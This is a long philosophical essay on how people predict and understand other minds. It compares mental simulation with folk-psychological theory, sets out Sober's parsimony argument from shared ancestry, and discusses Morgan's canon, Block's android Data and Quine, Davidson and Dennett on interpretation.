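The psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar tickets for a Super Bowl pool in an insurance office. She let some buyers choose their ticket and assigned tickets to the rest. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, buyers with assigned tickets asked for $1.96 on average, while buyers who had chosen their own asked for $8.67. Stich and Nichols read a description of the experiment to undergraduates, who predicted no significant difference between the two groups.

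Goldman and Harris replied that the students had used the wrong pretend inputs. Each of Langer's buyers knew about only one condition and kept the ticket for several days, but the students heard about both conditions and made their predictions within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols conceded that the criticism was fair.

In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues report a better test. Thirty people individually judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward. Half of them chose their ticket from three. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked what price they would sell it for. Another 77 people then each watched a videotape of someone going through the procedure in one of the two conditions, and predicted the price that person would ask. The person on the tape was working for the experimenters, so the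 predictions should be compared with the prices the thirty real participants set.

| | No choice of ticket | Choice of ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price that participants asked | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Average price that observers predicted | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| The same, without predictions above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

The difference between the prices participants asked was statistically significant, but neither difference between the predictions was. The observers came from the same population as the participants, so they presumably made decisions in a similar way, and the tape showed them everything that happened. Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers had relied on folk psychology, which contains no information about this effect.

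The result is less damaging than it looks. With the most extreme predictions removed, the observers did on average expect a higher price after a choice, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The effect they were supposed to predict is also somewhat in doubt. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues consistently failed to reproduce it in four experiments (*Choice or No Choice*, 1995). Nichols and colleagues suggest that culture might explain the failures, since the new participants were presumably Austrian and theirs were American. They add that the effect did occur in their own experiment, and that anyone simulating the person on the tape should have predicted it, however hard it is to reproduce. But that follows only if the choice of ticket caused the difference, because no method could have used the tape to predict a chance difference between two groups of fifteen people.

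### Errors that lean one way

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues from error without using the lottery example. She compares folk psychology to people's mistaken ideas about motion. Asked to draw the path of an inner tube after it leaves a spiral water slide, many people continue the curve, although seen from above the tube would go straight. Someone who tested a scale model might also make mistakes, but their errors would fall on both sides of the right answer. Saxe argues that errors about minds, like those about the water slide, tend to lean in one direction, as they would if people were applying a faulty theory.

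Saxe gives an example from an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman. A four-year-old and an adult see two dishes, one of red and green beads and the other of yellow beads. Both watch someone move a bead from the red and green dish into a bag. The bead is hidden as it is moved, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most children answer red, and none answer yellow. A child who successfully simulated the adult would realise that the adult doesn't know. A child who failed to set aside their own knowledge would answer green. Saxe thinks that the children are applying the mistaken rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

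Adults make similar mistakes. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. On average, people claimed as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to take credit for the good events and avoid blame for the bad. Undergraduates who didn't know the couples expected even more of this self-serving bias. If the spouses had used their own minds as a model for their partners', they should have expected their partners to be even-handed too.

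A consistent bias in people's errors doesn't by itself count against simulation, because leakage from the observer's own state would also bias errors towards that state. Saxe accepts that simulation can explain the curse of knowledge. The bead experiment is a better argument against simulation because the children's answer matches neither their own belief nor the adult's ignorance. A simulation theorist who blames the inputs would have to explain why the children got them wrong in that particular way. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds to this challenge by arguing that simulation can explain systematic mistakes by children and adults, including expecting others to be too rational or not rational enough.

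Saxe also points out that if people simulated each other accurately, much of social psychology would not surprise them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, for example, many ordinary volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Readers are usually astonished, though they have the same human minds as the volunteers. A nonhuman mind that had read Milgram's results would predict the next group of volunteers better than a human who hadn't.

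### How to test the wrong-inputs reply

Goldman could use this reply to explain away any failed prediction unless it also implies something we can check. If wrong inputs cause the errors, people should predict better as their own situation comes closer to the other person's, even if they learn no psychology. Experimenters could let observers choose a lottery ticket, or give them a mug to keep, before asking what someone else in that position would charge for it. If an observer wanted six dollars for her ticket but still expected others to want two, it would be hard to keep blaming the inputs. A correct prediction would be less decisive, since the observer might have generalised from what she had just done.

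Another test is to tell observers about an effect without putting them through it. Nichols and colleagues argue that general facts about psychology should make no difference to someone who predicts purely by simulation. So if reading one sentence about the endowment effect improved people's predictions, they would have to be using that information as well as any simulation. But they might still simulate first and then correct the answer, so the result would refute only the view that people predict by simulation alone.

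### Combining the two

Many philosophers and psychologists now think that people use both simulation and theory, although they disagree about which plays the larger role. Goldman and Heal favor simulation. In a later book, Nichols and Stich favor theory, supplemented by simulation. They noticed that people predict some things well, such as what others will infer from evidence, and others badly, such as biased decisions. They proposed presuming that simulation produces the accurate predictions. Saxe disagrees because a rough theory can also be right most of the time.

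The lottery experiment offers some support for a mixture. The observers also had to predict the taped person's grammar judgements, and 84 percent of their answers were correct by the experimenters' own standard of grammaticality. The same people watching the same tape did poorly at the task about prices but well at this task, where simulation is the natural explanation.

A hybrid theory must specify when people use each method, or it can explain any result. Heal proposes that simulation covers rational thought and theory covers the rest. Stich and Nichols call this restriction unprincipled in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* and propose a different one. Saxe suggests that the methods could work together on a single prediction, with folk psychology supplying the inputs and limiting how the simulation runs. She notes that this would account for all the errors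 but give up the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

Even simulating oneself may involve a theory of how one's mind works. In *Pretending not to know reveals a capacity for model-based self-simulation*, Mazor and colleagues studied people who had to act as though they didn't know something, in one experiment while playing the game Battleship. They conclude that people can simulate their own decisions, but do so with a rich though simplified model of their minds. If that is generally true, someone who simulates another person may be using a simplified model of the mental processes they share, and that model can leave out the quirks of those processes.

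Some hybrid account seems most likely. If so, an insider would have an advantage when the other mind's process is hard to describe but easy to run, as with grammar. The advantage would shrink when the hard part is finding out what the other person believes and wants, because an outsider can learn that too.

### Minds with unfamiliar emotions

If simulation works because minds are alike, it should mislead us when they aren't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, makes this argument in *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay named after science-fiction aliens who look strange but think like modern Americans. He calls our usual way of understanding other people "empathic inference". We can't predict another person's brain by tracking its neurons, so we use our own brains to imitate it.

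Yudkowsky thinks that using our own minds as a model more or less works among humans because evolution has made us very similar. In a species that reproduces sexually, each child combines genes from two parents, and complex mental machinery wouldn't fit together if every individual had a different design. The only minds our ancestors had to model in detail were human. But if an alien has an emotion that we have never felt, we can't imitate it, and if it lacks one of ours, we may wrongly supply it. Yudkowsky imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers, and better jokes wouldn't help it understand what is funny. He adds that we shouldn't pity the alien, since we have never "antled", a word he invented for something that we lack.

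The danger is greater because a bad simulation feels much like a good one. If we ask what we would do in the alien's place, we always get an answer, but we can't tell from that answer whether the alien's mind works differently from ours.

The argument assumes that we predict people mainly by imitation. Yudkowsky supports this by noting that no one can write a computer program that predicts people as well as people do, but we may be using a theory that we can't state. He also assumes that humans share the same basic emotions, so an obvious test is to study people who lack a feeling that others have.

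How well we can predict the alien's behaviour also depends on how much of it comes from the unfamiliar emotion. If the alien believes that its ship is leaking and wants to survive, we can probably predict that it will look for the leak, whatever its fear is like. Heal thinks we can simulate this sort of reasoning. Prediction would be harder if the emotion gave the alien desires that we would never have guessed. We would then have to learn what it wanted by watching it before our own reasoning could help us predict what it would do.

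Yudkowsky gives natural selection as an example of something that doesn't work like us, since it produces complicated designs without feeling or wanting anything. Biologists kept explaining it as though it shared human purposes, and he says it took clear mathematics and overwhelming experimental evidence to stop them. He makes the same complaint about how people think of AI. But the biologists eventually developed a good theory of natural selection by giving up on empathy.

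## Shared ancestry as evidence about another mind

People who use their own minds as a model always get an answer, even when the other mind works differently, so they need an independent reason to think the two are alike. Common descent might provide one. For example, people comfort their young because they feel empathy, so someone who sees a chimpanzee pick up her crying infant might conclude that she feels it too. But she might just dislike the noise and have learned how to stop it. Does our common ancestry with chimpanzees make empathy the better explanation?

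In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober asks how much our own empathy adds to the evidence that another creature feels empathy when it behaves as we do. He sets aside whether the creature's behaviour alone would be enough to establish this. If it were, learning that people feel empathy when they do the same thing would hardly weaken the case.

Sober thinks it adds nothing by itself. He owns a purple bow tie, which is no reason to think that you do, but he also has a navel, and it seems sensible to infer that you have one. Mental states vary in the same way. If thirst usually makes him drink, it probably makes other people drink too. But if he walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, he shouldn't assume that the other people on the street crave it too. In all four cases he has a sample of one, himself, so sample size can't explain why some of these inferences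 are better than others.

Whether an observation supports a claim depends on what else we know. The statistician I. J. Good made this point about the claim that all ravens are black, which a black raven seems to support. Suppose a birdwatcher knows that she is on one of two islands. One has a hundred ravens, all black. The other has a thousand black ravens and one white one. Each island also has a million other birds. If she picks a bird at random and it is a black raven, that is evidence that she is on the island where the claim is false. Similarly, a fact about our own minds is evidence about a chimpanzee's only if we assume something about how the two are connected.

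### One evolutionary change or two

Sober takes the connection from evolutionary biology, where a principle called cladistic parsimony favours the family tree that requires the fewest changes. Sparrows and robins have wings, but crocodiles don't. If their distant ancestors were wingless, a tree that makes sparrows and robins each other's closest relatives requires only one change, the origin of wings. A tree that puts robins closer to crocodiles requires at least two, so the wings support the first tree.

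The same reasoning applies to minds. Let B be a behaviour, M the mental state that produces it in us, and A another mechanism that could produce it. In the chimpanzee example, B is comforting the young, M is empathy and A is a learned response to an unpleasant noise. We know that Self, the human, has B and M, and that Other, the chimpanzee, has B. We don't know whether Other has M or A.

Suppose a distant ancestor had none of these. If both species have M, it could have evolved once, before their lineages split. If one has M and the other has A, at least two changes must have occurred. Parsimony therefore favours attributing M to the chimpanzee.

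This result depends on what the ancestor was like. Sober points out in a footnote that the two hypotheses tie if A is the ancestral condition. Empathy then has to evolve only once on either hypothesis, before the split if chimpanzees have it and after the split if they don't. A mental trait could plausibly have appeared only in our lineage, because the human brain has roughly tripled in size since the split.

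It can also be hard to say what counts as the same behaviour. One philosophy teacher wrote in a handout published by MIT OpenCourseWare that it was unclear what B and M were supposed to be. Sober says only that the two creatures needn't make the same movements, and that we must be able to recognise the shared behaviour without already knowing what produces it. This leaves a lot of freedom in how to describe a behaviour. Far fewer species fit "holding a crying infant" than "looking after the young", so the choice of description could change what we conclude about what evolved once.

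### From parsimony to probability

Evolution doesn't have to involve the fewest possible changes, so it isn't obvious why we should prefer hypotheses with fewer changes. Sober thinks parsimony matters here only to the extent that it reflects likelihood, in the statistician R. A. Fisher's technical sense. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the observations would be if it were true, not how probable the hypothesis itself is. For example, a coin with two heads is certain to land heads, but seeing a coin land heads once is a poor reason to believe it has two heads.

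In these terms, Sober's central claim is:

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

The vertical bar means "given that". So humans are more likely to feel empathy if chimpanzees feel it than if chimpanzees have some other mechanism, and the fact that we feel it favours the hypothesis that they do too. This claim follows from three assumptions.

- Heritability: a descendant is more likely to have M if its ancestor had M than if its ancestor had A. Descendants don't have to resemble their ancestors most of the time. M could usually disappear, as long as it would be rarer still in descendants of an ancestor with A.
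- Chance: every probability involved is strictly between 0 and 1, so nothing is certain or impossible.
- Screening-off: once the lineages split, they evolve independently of each other.

Sober expects most biologists to agree that these assumptions hold fairly generally. He allows that independence sometimes fails, because a trait that evolves in one lineage can affect what evolves in another that lives alongside it.

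Screening-off also explains why our own case is informative. Our case is evidence of what the common ancestor was like, which is in turn evidence of what the chimpanzee is like. If we somehow learned which mechanism the ancestor had, we could learn nothing more about the chimpanzee from our own empathy.

Sober notes that the argument works equally well if a brain state produces both the behaviour and the feeling M, and M itself has no effects. Even someone who doubts that feelings affect what we do can therefore use it.

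### How much one's own case is worth

The inequality gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength. To see how much the strength may vary, suppose that the most recent common ancestor of Self and Other was equally likely to have M or A, and that each lineage has since switched to the other mechanism with probability c.

If Other has M, the ancestor had M with probability 1 − c, in which case Self has M only if its lineage didn't switch. The ancestor had A with probability c, in which case Self has M only if its lineage did switch. The same steps, starting from Other having A, give the other likelihood:

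Pr(Self has M | Other has M) = (1 − c)² + c²

Pr(Self has M | Other has A) = 2c(1 − c)

In the example at the start, a man heard a cry that by itself made distress 60 percent likely. The last column of the table shows whether his own case should change that figure for three values of c, assuming that the 60 percent rests only on facts about the one who cried.

| Chance that each lineage switched (c) | Likelihood if Other has M | Likelihood if Other has A | A probability of 60 percent becomes |
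| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 87 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 62 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60 percent |

His own case is strong evidence when c is 0.1. When c is 0.4, it is almost no evidence, even though the lineages are still more likely to have kept their mechanism than to have switched. When c is 0.5, it is no evidence.

The gap between the likelihoods is (1 − 2c)². It shrinks the longer ago the common ancestor lived, because a lineage with enough time to switch back and forth becomes equally likely to end up with either mechanism. If the ancestor had lived twice as long ago and the pace of change were the same, c would rise from 0.1 to 0.18 and the likelihoods would become 0.70 and 0.30.

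The primatologist Frans de Waal, who also defends the parsimony argument, says it is strongest for close relatives. Sober shows this follows if traits change at the same rate in every lineage, but may not hold otherwise. Suppose c is 0.1 for the other animal's lineage but 0.4 for ours. The likelihoods are then 0.58 and 0.42, so we would be a poor guide even to a relative that had hardly changed. Nobody knows the value of c for empathy in either lineage.

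None of these calculations requires the observer to be Self, so an outsider who knows why people comfort their children can use shared ancestry as evidence just as well as people can.

### The two urns

Sober answers the single-case objection with two urns of coloured balls in unknown proportions. If the urns are independent, we can't learn anything about one by drawing balls from the other, even a thousand of them. But if somebody filled both urns from the same barrel, drawing a single green ball from one may be evidence about the other.

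A critic who says that my mind is no guide to yours is therefore claiming that our minds are independent, like unconnected urns. Sober points out that this is a factual claim, and we have no more right to assume it in advance than to assume the opposite. Ayer's thousands of observations all come from one mind, like balls drawn from a single urn.

But it seems we would have to look inside the other urn to find out whether the two urns are connected. To learn that M is heritable, for instance, we need some idea of which individuals have it. Sober grants that this may require reasonable, if tentative, opinions about other minds, but he thinks that is acceptable because the incremental question doesn't ask us to start from complete ignorance. This seems right, but it means the argument can't persuade someone who doubts that other minds exist. It is more useful to someone who already believes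 in some other minds and wonders how far to extend what they know.

### When the inference fails

If a behaviour evolved separately in two lineages, they may not have inherited its cause from a common ancestor either. Suppose that humans and one species of bird comforted their companions, but none of the many species between them on the family tree did. The simplest explanation would be that comforting evolved twice. That explanation would require the same number of evolutionary changes whether the bird's comforting came from empathy or from something else. We could therefore no longer use human empathy as evidence that the bird feels empathy, though the separate evolution wouldn't be evidence that it doesn't.

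Known differences between two species' brains can also defeat the inference. Suppose comforting depends on one kind of brain circuit in people and another in chimpanzees, and their common ancestor had neither. Then at least two changes in the brain must have occurred, whether or not the chimpanzee feels what a person feels. Different circuits might still produce the same mental state, as many philosophers think they can, but it is no longer simpler to suppose they do. No two brains are identical, so the difference has to be relevant to the mental state in question. Deciding which differences are relevant takes some knowledge of how the brain produces that state.

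The inference also fails for abilities that produce no distinctive behaviour. Sober's example is whether chimpanzees have beliefs about what others believe or want, or only beliefs about things like food. Adult humans have both kinds. If beliefs about things came first, each kind must have evolved at least once on either hypothesis, so parsimony favours neither. Parsimony becomes relevant only if chimpanzees do something that beliefs about food and other objects can't explain.

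Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes experiments in which people removed food if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it. The chimpanzees learned to reach in ways that the experimenters couldn't detect. They may have formed beliefs about what the experimenters could see and hear, or they may have learned what to do from how the experimenters behaved, without any idea of what was in their minds. Supporters of each explanation appeal to simplicity. Sceptics prefer the behavioural explanation because it attributes fewer abilities to the chimpanzees. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call prefer the explanation based on beliefs because it covers many different experiments, whereas the behavioural one needs a new rule for each.

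Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, proposes a test of whether two responses come from a single belief about the experimenter or are triggered separately by the situation. If the situation stays the same, responses produced by one belief should tend to occur together, because the belief is sometimes there and sometimes not, while responses triggered separately should vary independently. An outsider could check this without using their own mind as evidence. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli is less hopeful. Looking back after twenty years on a book about his work with chimpanzees, he wrote that his earlier optimism about experiments revealing higher-order thought in animals needed "considerable dampening".

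### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

Students of animal behaviour have long worried about anthropomorphism, the mistake of reading human mental states into animals. To guard against it, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog learned to open a gate after accidentally lifting the latch with its head. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches.

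De Waal worries about the opposite mistake, which he calls anthropodenial, the refusal to recognise humanlike traits in animals that have them. He argues that when chimpanzees, our close relatives, behave as we do, it is simpler to assume that they have similar minds than to invent a separate mechanism.

People often treat the canon as a principle of simplicity too, but on that reading it favors explanations with fewer mental faculties, while de Waal favors those with fewer evolutionary changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the hypothesis with fewer evolutionary changes may attribute more cognitive processes to an animal. For instance, it may attribute to chimpanzees a humanlike grasp of causes in addition to simple learning by association.

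Morgan himself didn't base the canon on simplicity. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and he thought the simplest view of animals was that they are just like us. He meant the canon to counteract the temptation to see them that way.

Sober thinks this purpose can't justify the canon. The canon makes us less likely to credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but more likely to deny it one it has. A rule that encouraged anthropomorphism would have the opposite fault. When the two hypotheses tie, as they do over beliefs about beliefs, parsimony supports agnosticism, while the canon requires us to deny the higher faculty. In his 2026 article, Sober calls these the "razor of silence" and the "razor of denial". Someone with no evidence that chimpanzees read minds has a good reason to stop asserting that they do, but needs a further argument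 to assert that they don't.

De Waal also claims too much, according to Sober's 2018 paper. He is right that similar minds require fewer evolutionary changes, but it is doubtful that this makes them more probable than different ones. The presence of a trait in humans only raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too. If that probability rises from 2 percent to 5 percent, de Waal has some evidence for his view, but chimpanzees still probably lack the trait. If comforting turned out to have evolved separately in the two species, or to depend on quite different circuits in each, he would not have even this weak evidence.

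Sober wrote in 2000 that Morgan's own argument for the canon did not work, but he has since become more sympathetic. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) say the argument assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty can account for everything an animal does, the higher one would have brought no advantage, so it presumably never evolved. They call this a good argument but don't set out to defend it or the canon. I doubt that either assumption holds generally, since a faculty might arise as a by-product or matter only in situations that nobody has observed.

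Philosophers have criticised the canon for decades, but Fitzpatrick acknowledges in *Against Morgan's Canon* that it still strongly influences research. It may do some good as a habit of checking simpler explanations first. It is harmless, or nearly so, if researchers who find a simpler explanation say that they don't know whether the animal has the higher faculty.

### Teachers, extraterrestrials and computers

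Ancestry is only one way of connecting two minds. Sober argues that any common cause can support an inference from Self to Other if it correlates their relevant states. Suppose two chess players studied with the same coach, and both refuse to give up a bishop for two pawns. If one refuses because of a rule the coach taught, this is some evidence that the other is following the same rule. In the invented example, the coach would take the ancestor's place, and c would be the chance that a student had abandoned the coach's reason for another. For this habit, a stranger with the same coach may be a better guide to a player than the player's brother.

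Sober speculates that our own case is no evidence at all about extraterrestrials, who share no ancestors with us. This may be too strong. Sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies separately because water resists both in the same way. Someone who had seen only dolphins could reasonably guess that fast swimmers on another planet are streamlined too. If there are few workable ways to produce some behaviour, the fact that M evolved here is a little evidence that it would evolve elsewhere. Similarly, if separate machines filled the urns but work on the same principles, a ball from one urn can still be evidence about the other. Such evidence is probably weak for anything as specific as empathy.

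Sober's more tentative conclusion, that the inference also fails for computers, is easier to accept. A chess program may choose the same move as a grandmaster by examining millions of positions that the grandmaster never considers. An engineer could copy a human mechanism, which would create a common cause. Whether language models' training on human writing also creates one is debatable.

Extraterrestrials and computers could still have minds, and we could still infer those minds from behaviour. Sober sees no reason why a science of the mind couldn't work entirely from the outside. We would have to ask which hypothesis best explains what they do, without favouring the hypothesis that they are like us.

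### A being that acts like us but has a different kind of brain

That method may not work for consciousness. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), the philosopher Ned Block imagines that the inner states of Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek*, have all the causes and effects that common sense associates with ours. Data's equivalent of pain, for example, follows injuries and makes him moan. But the machinery that produces these effects, perhaps a brain of silicon chips, is fundamentally different from ours. Data is the reverse of Nagel's bat, which has a mammal's brain like ours but uses a sense we lack.

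Block thinks that our reasons for attributing mental states to other people rest on the sort of common cause that Sober describes, so they don't fully apply to Data. Data's behaviour is still a reason to think that he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel that reason. If the state that plays the role of pain in some android turned out to be the one that regulates the pituitary gland in people, we would have less reason to think that the android was in pain, because we don't feel that process. Block stipulates that Data's brain doesn't overlap with ours even in this way. That removes one reason for denying that he is conscious, and the difference between his brain and ours isn't enough to show that he isn't. Block concludes that we have no adequate ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and that we can't even conceive of one.

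If scientists discovered that human consciousness depends on some pattern of activity that silicon can also have, they could look for that pattern in Data. But they still couldn't tell whether an android that lacked the pattern was conscious. For example, a mathematical law relates people's judgements of brightness to the intensity of the light. If Data's judgements didn't follow that law, he might have no sensations, or the law might describe human nervous systems and not sensation in general. Block argues that we would already need to know whether Data was conscious to decide between these explanations.

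Block thinks this creates a tension between two widely held views. The first is that consciousness probably has a scientific nature, so that if two creatures have the same experience, they share a physical property that explains it. This suggests that Data isn't conscious. The second is that consciousness is a real phenomenon whose presence may be hidden from us, which leaves open whether Data is conscious. Consciousness might have more than one physical basis, just as two different minerals are both called jade. But jade is little more than a shared name, while if Data's pain really feels like ours, that similarity needs an explanation, and "either neurons or silicon" doesn't provide one. Block thinks consciousness could have more than one physical basis, but that we could never have a good reason to believe it does.

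Brian McLaughlin objects that behaviour matters mostly as evidence of what is inside. We believe that babies are conscious even though they act very differently from adults, because they have the same kind of body and brain. We are also confident that someone with paralysis and advanced Alzheimer's disease still has sensations. A robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it felt anything. Once we learn what the android Data is made of, McLaughlin argues, we should conclude that he isn't conscious.

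Block agrees that physical similarity is a large part of our reason for believing that other people are conscious, but not that it is the whole reason. Data's behaviour might resemble ours because he is conscious like us, even if his consciousness has a different physical basis. Block seems to have the stronger argument. McLaughlin's examples show that a brain like ours can be a good reason to attribute consciousness when behaviour is missing, but not that a creature needs such a brain.

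Block says the same problem arises, in a more complicated form, for real creatures such as the octopus, which differs from us in both brain and behaviour. The octopus is at least related to us, but so distantly that c may be close to 0.5 for most mental traits.

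## The view that an outsider can understand a mind by interpreting it

If we met an extraterrestrial unrelated to humans, we would have to start from what it said and did. Two American philosophers, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, worked out how far someone could get that way, though their examples are about people. They imagined an investigator who arrives among speakers of an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. They mainly wanted to explain what gives words their meaning, but their work also explains how an outsider might find out what other people think.

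### The linguist and the rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine's investigator is a linguist. A rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she first has to work out which of his responses mean yes and no. Then she asks him "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and keeps the guess if he agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when none is. Once she has collected enough sentences that people judge by looking, she tries to divide them into words and uses those words to translate sentences that nobody can check by looking.

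Quine thought the evidence would never single out one translation. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, so "gavagai" might mean "attached rabbit part". The linguist couldn't settle the question by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. She would have to know which local expression means "the same", and someone who preferred the other translation could take that expression to mean "part of the same animal". With enough adjustments like this, two translators might write manuals that contradict each other but fit everything the villagers are disposed to say. Quine concluded that neither manual would be wrong, because there is no fact beyond those dispositions for a manual to get right.

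Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but if it is true, insiders lack one advantage they seem to have. The villagers learned to talk by watching and listening to each other, so the linguist could collect all the evidence they have about their neighbours' meanings. Even if only one manual were right, she could use the other and still predict what people would say.

### Giving the speaker credit

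Davidson pointed out in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) that the investigator starts with two unknowns. When Kurt says "Es regnet", his choice of words depends on what he believes about the weather and on what the sentence means in his language. The investigator could work out either from the other, but she can observe only that he accepts the sentence as true in some circumstances and not in others.

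His solution is to assume that people are mostly right about what is going on around them. If Kurt and his neighbours accept "Es regnet" when it is raining near them and reject it when it isn't, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

The principle of charity allows for mistakes. Davidson gives the example of a friend who looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the rear mast. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently than we do. Either way, we assume that he sees a boat, that he knows it is on the water, and much else. Davidson thought we have to make such assumptions, because if nearly all the beliefs we attributed to someone were false, we would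 have no reason to think they were about boats at all.

Interpreting people so that they are right as often as possible can still give silly results. Richard Grandy imagined a party guest, Paul, who says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher, but in the garden, where Paul can't see him, a philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party. An interpreter following the principle of charity would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, since that makes his statement true. It is much more sensible to think Paul is wrong about the man in front of him. Grandy therefore proposed attributing beliefs and desires whose connections to each other and to the world are as similar to our own as possible. This gives the right answer about Paul, but it brings interpretation closer to mental simulation, and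 it will work less well for a creature that doesn't make our kinds of mistakes.

### What interpreters and speakers must share

Davidson later divided charity into the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent and the assumption that the speaker responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in similar circumstances. The interpreter doesn't need the same senses as the speaker if she has some way to detect what the speaker is responding to. If an extraterrestrial were blind but could sense magnetic fields, an interpreter who expected it to talk about what she could see would soon be confused, but she could use a compass to detect the fields.

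In his later work, Davidson also asked what makes a thought about one thing and not another. When someone sees a rabbit and says so, the causes of her remark include the rabbit, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina. Davidson's explanation of why she is talking about the rabbit and not her retina, which he called triangulation, requires a second creature that reacts to the same things and to her. If we trace each one's reaction back through its causes, the two lines meet at the rabbit. A parent can teach a child the word "table" because both find tables similar and the parent also finds the child's reactions to tables similar. The lesson would fail if the child didn't group tables together.

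Davidson argued that an interpreter and a speaker must sort things in roughly the same way. He supposed that evolution and learning explain why people do, but his argument doesn't depend on that explanation. An extraterrestrial that happened to sort things as we do would meet this requirement, even if it were unrelated to any life on Earth.

Quine needed an explanation more urgently, because in 1960 he had defined the meaning of a sentence like "Gavagai" by the sensory stimulation that would prompt the speaker to agree or disagree. No two people have the same nerve endings, or even exactly the same arrangement of them, so it was unclear how the linguist and the villager could receive the same stimulation. In "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996), he decided that they didn't have to, as long as scenes that look alike to the linguist usually look alike to the villager too. He called this a pre-established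 harmony, Leibniz's name for things that correspond without influencing each other. He attributed it to natural selection, which favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led them to expect the right things. Hubálek (2025) quotes Quine as writing that natural selection "dissolves disparateness of neural input into a like output".

Quine did not object to using the theory of evolution to explain how people understand each other, though this may look circular because scientists could only develop the theory by understanding each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that he denied philosophers have any standpoint outside science from which to justify science.

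Understanding by interpretation therefore does seem to require shared evolution, though this may be a fairly weak condition. Natural selection can produce the same standards of similarity in separate lineages if the same regularities matter to both. Almost any hunter, for instance, needs to recognise the same prey from several angles. People also outgrow the standards they were born with. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes our sense of similarity becoming less subjective as science develops. Diamond and pencil lead look nothing alike, but a chemist classes both as carbon, and so might an extraterrestrial chemist with quite different eyes. The two chemists would still need to share some simpler judgements of similarity before they could discover that they had the same idea.

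### Predicting what a mind ought to do

Daniel Dennett, who doubted that simulation was a real alternative to having a theory, proposed a method of interpretation that doesn't require language. In "True Believers" (1981), he describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to use physics. The second is to assume that it works as its designer intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. The third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we expect it to do whatever would best get it what it wants. People playing a chess computer do this when they assume that it will see a threat to its queen and move the queen.

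The intentional stance is a form of theory-based mindreading that uses very little psychology beyond the assumption of rationality. For Dennett, having beliefs is just being something whose behaviour this method reliably predicts over a wide range of situations.

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. One of them watches a woman answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. A human listener can now predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian could predict this only by calculating the motions of a vast number of particles, so the human's success would seem miraculous to the Martian. Dennett thinks a Martian who never learned to talk about beliefs and desires would miss a real pattern in human behaviour, despite making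 perfect predictions.

Stephen Stich objected that people are often irrational. In his example, a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change. From the intentional stance, we can work out that he ought to give 13 cents, but not that he will make a mistake, or which one. Dennett answers that we then have to stop treating the boy as ideally rational and ask how his mind works. That is reasonable, but it means an outsider cannot always understand a mind by interpreting it as rational. Another child who tends to make the same slips in subtraction could perhaps predict the boy's mistake by doing the sum herself.

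A related objection is that two things can behave alike even though their mechanisms are very different. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but hardly anyone would say it was thinking. Dennett replies that such a machine is impossible because there are far too many conversations to store. He argues that anything that could talk to us for an hour would need a more interesting mechanism than looking up replies, so its conversation would be good evidence of thought. This seems right, but it only means that we can often infer from behaviour that some intelligent process is at work, not which one. Dennett agrees that we need the other two methods to find that out.

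To use the intentional stance on a strange creature, we also have to know what it needs and what it can perceive. *Can We Understand Nonhuman Minds Without Folk Psychology?* (Waldberg, 2023) discusses this problem in animal research. Some psychologists think that explaining animals with everyday concepts like belief slows the science. Kristin Andrews thinks researchers need these concepts, partly to sort behaviour into types before they can study it. Waldberg suspects that both sides are right, and that the trouble comes from concepts that are specifically human.

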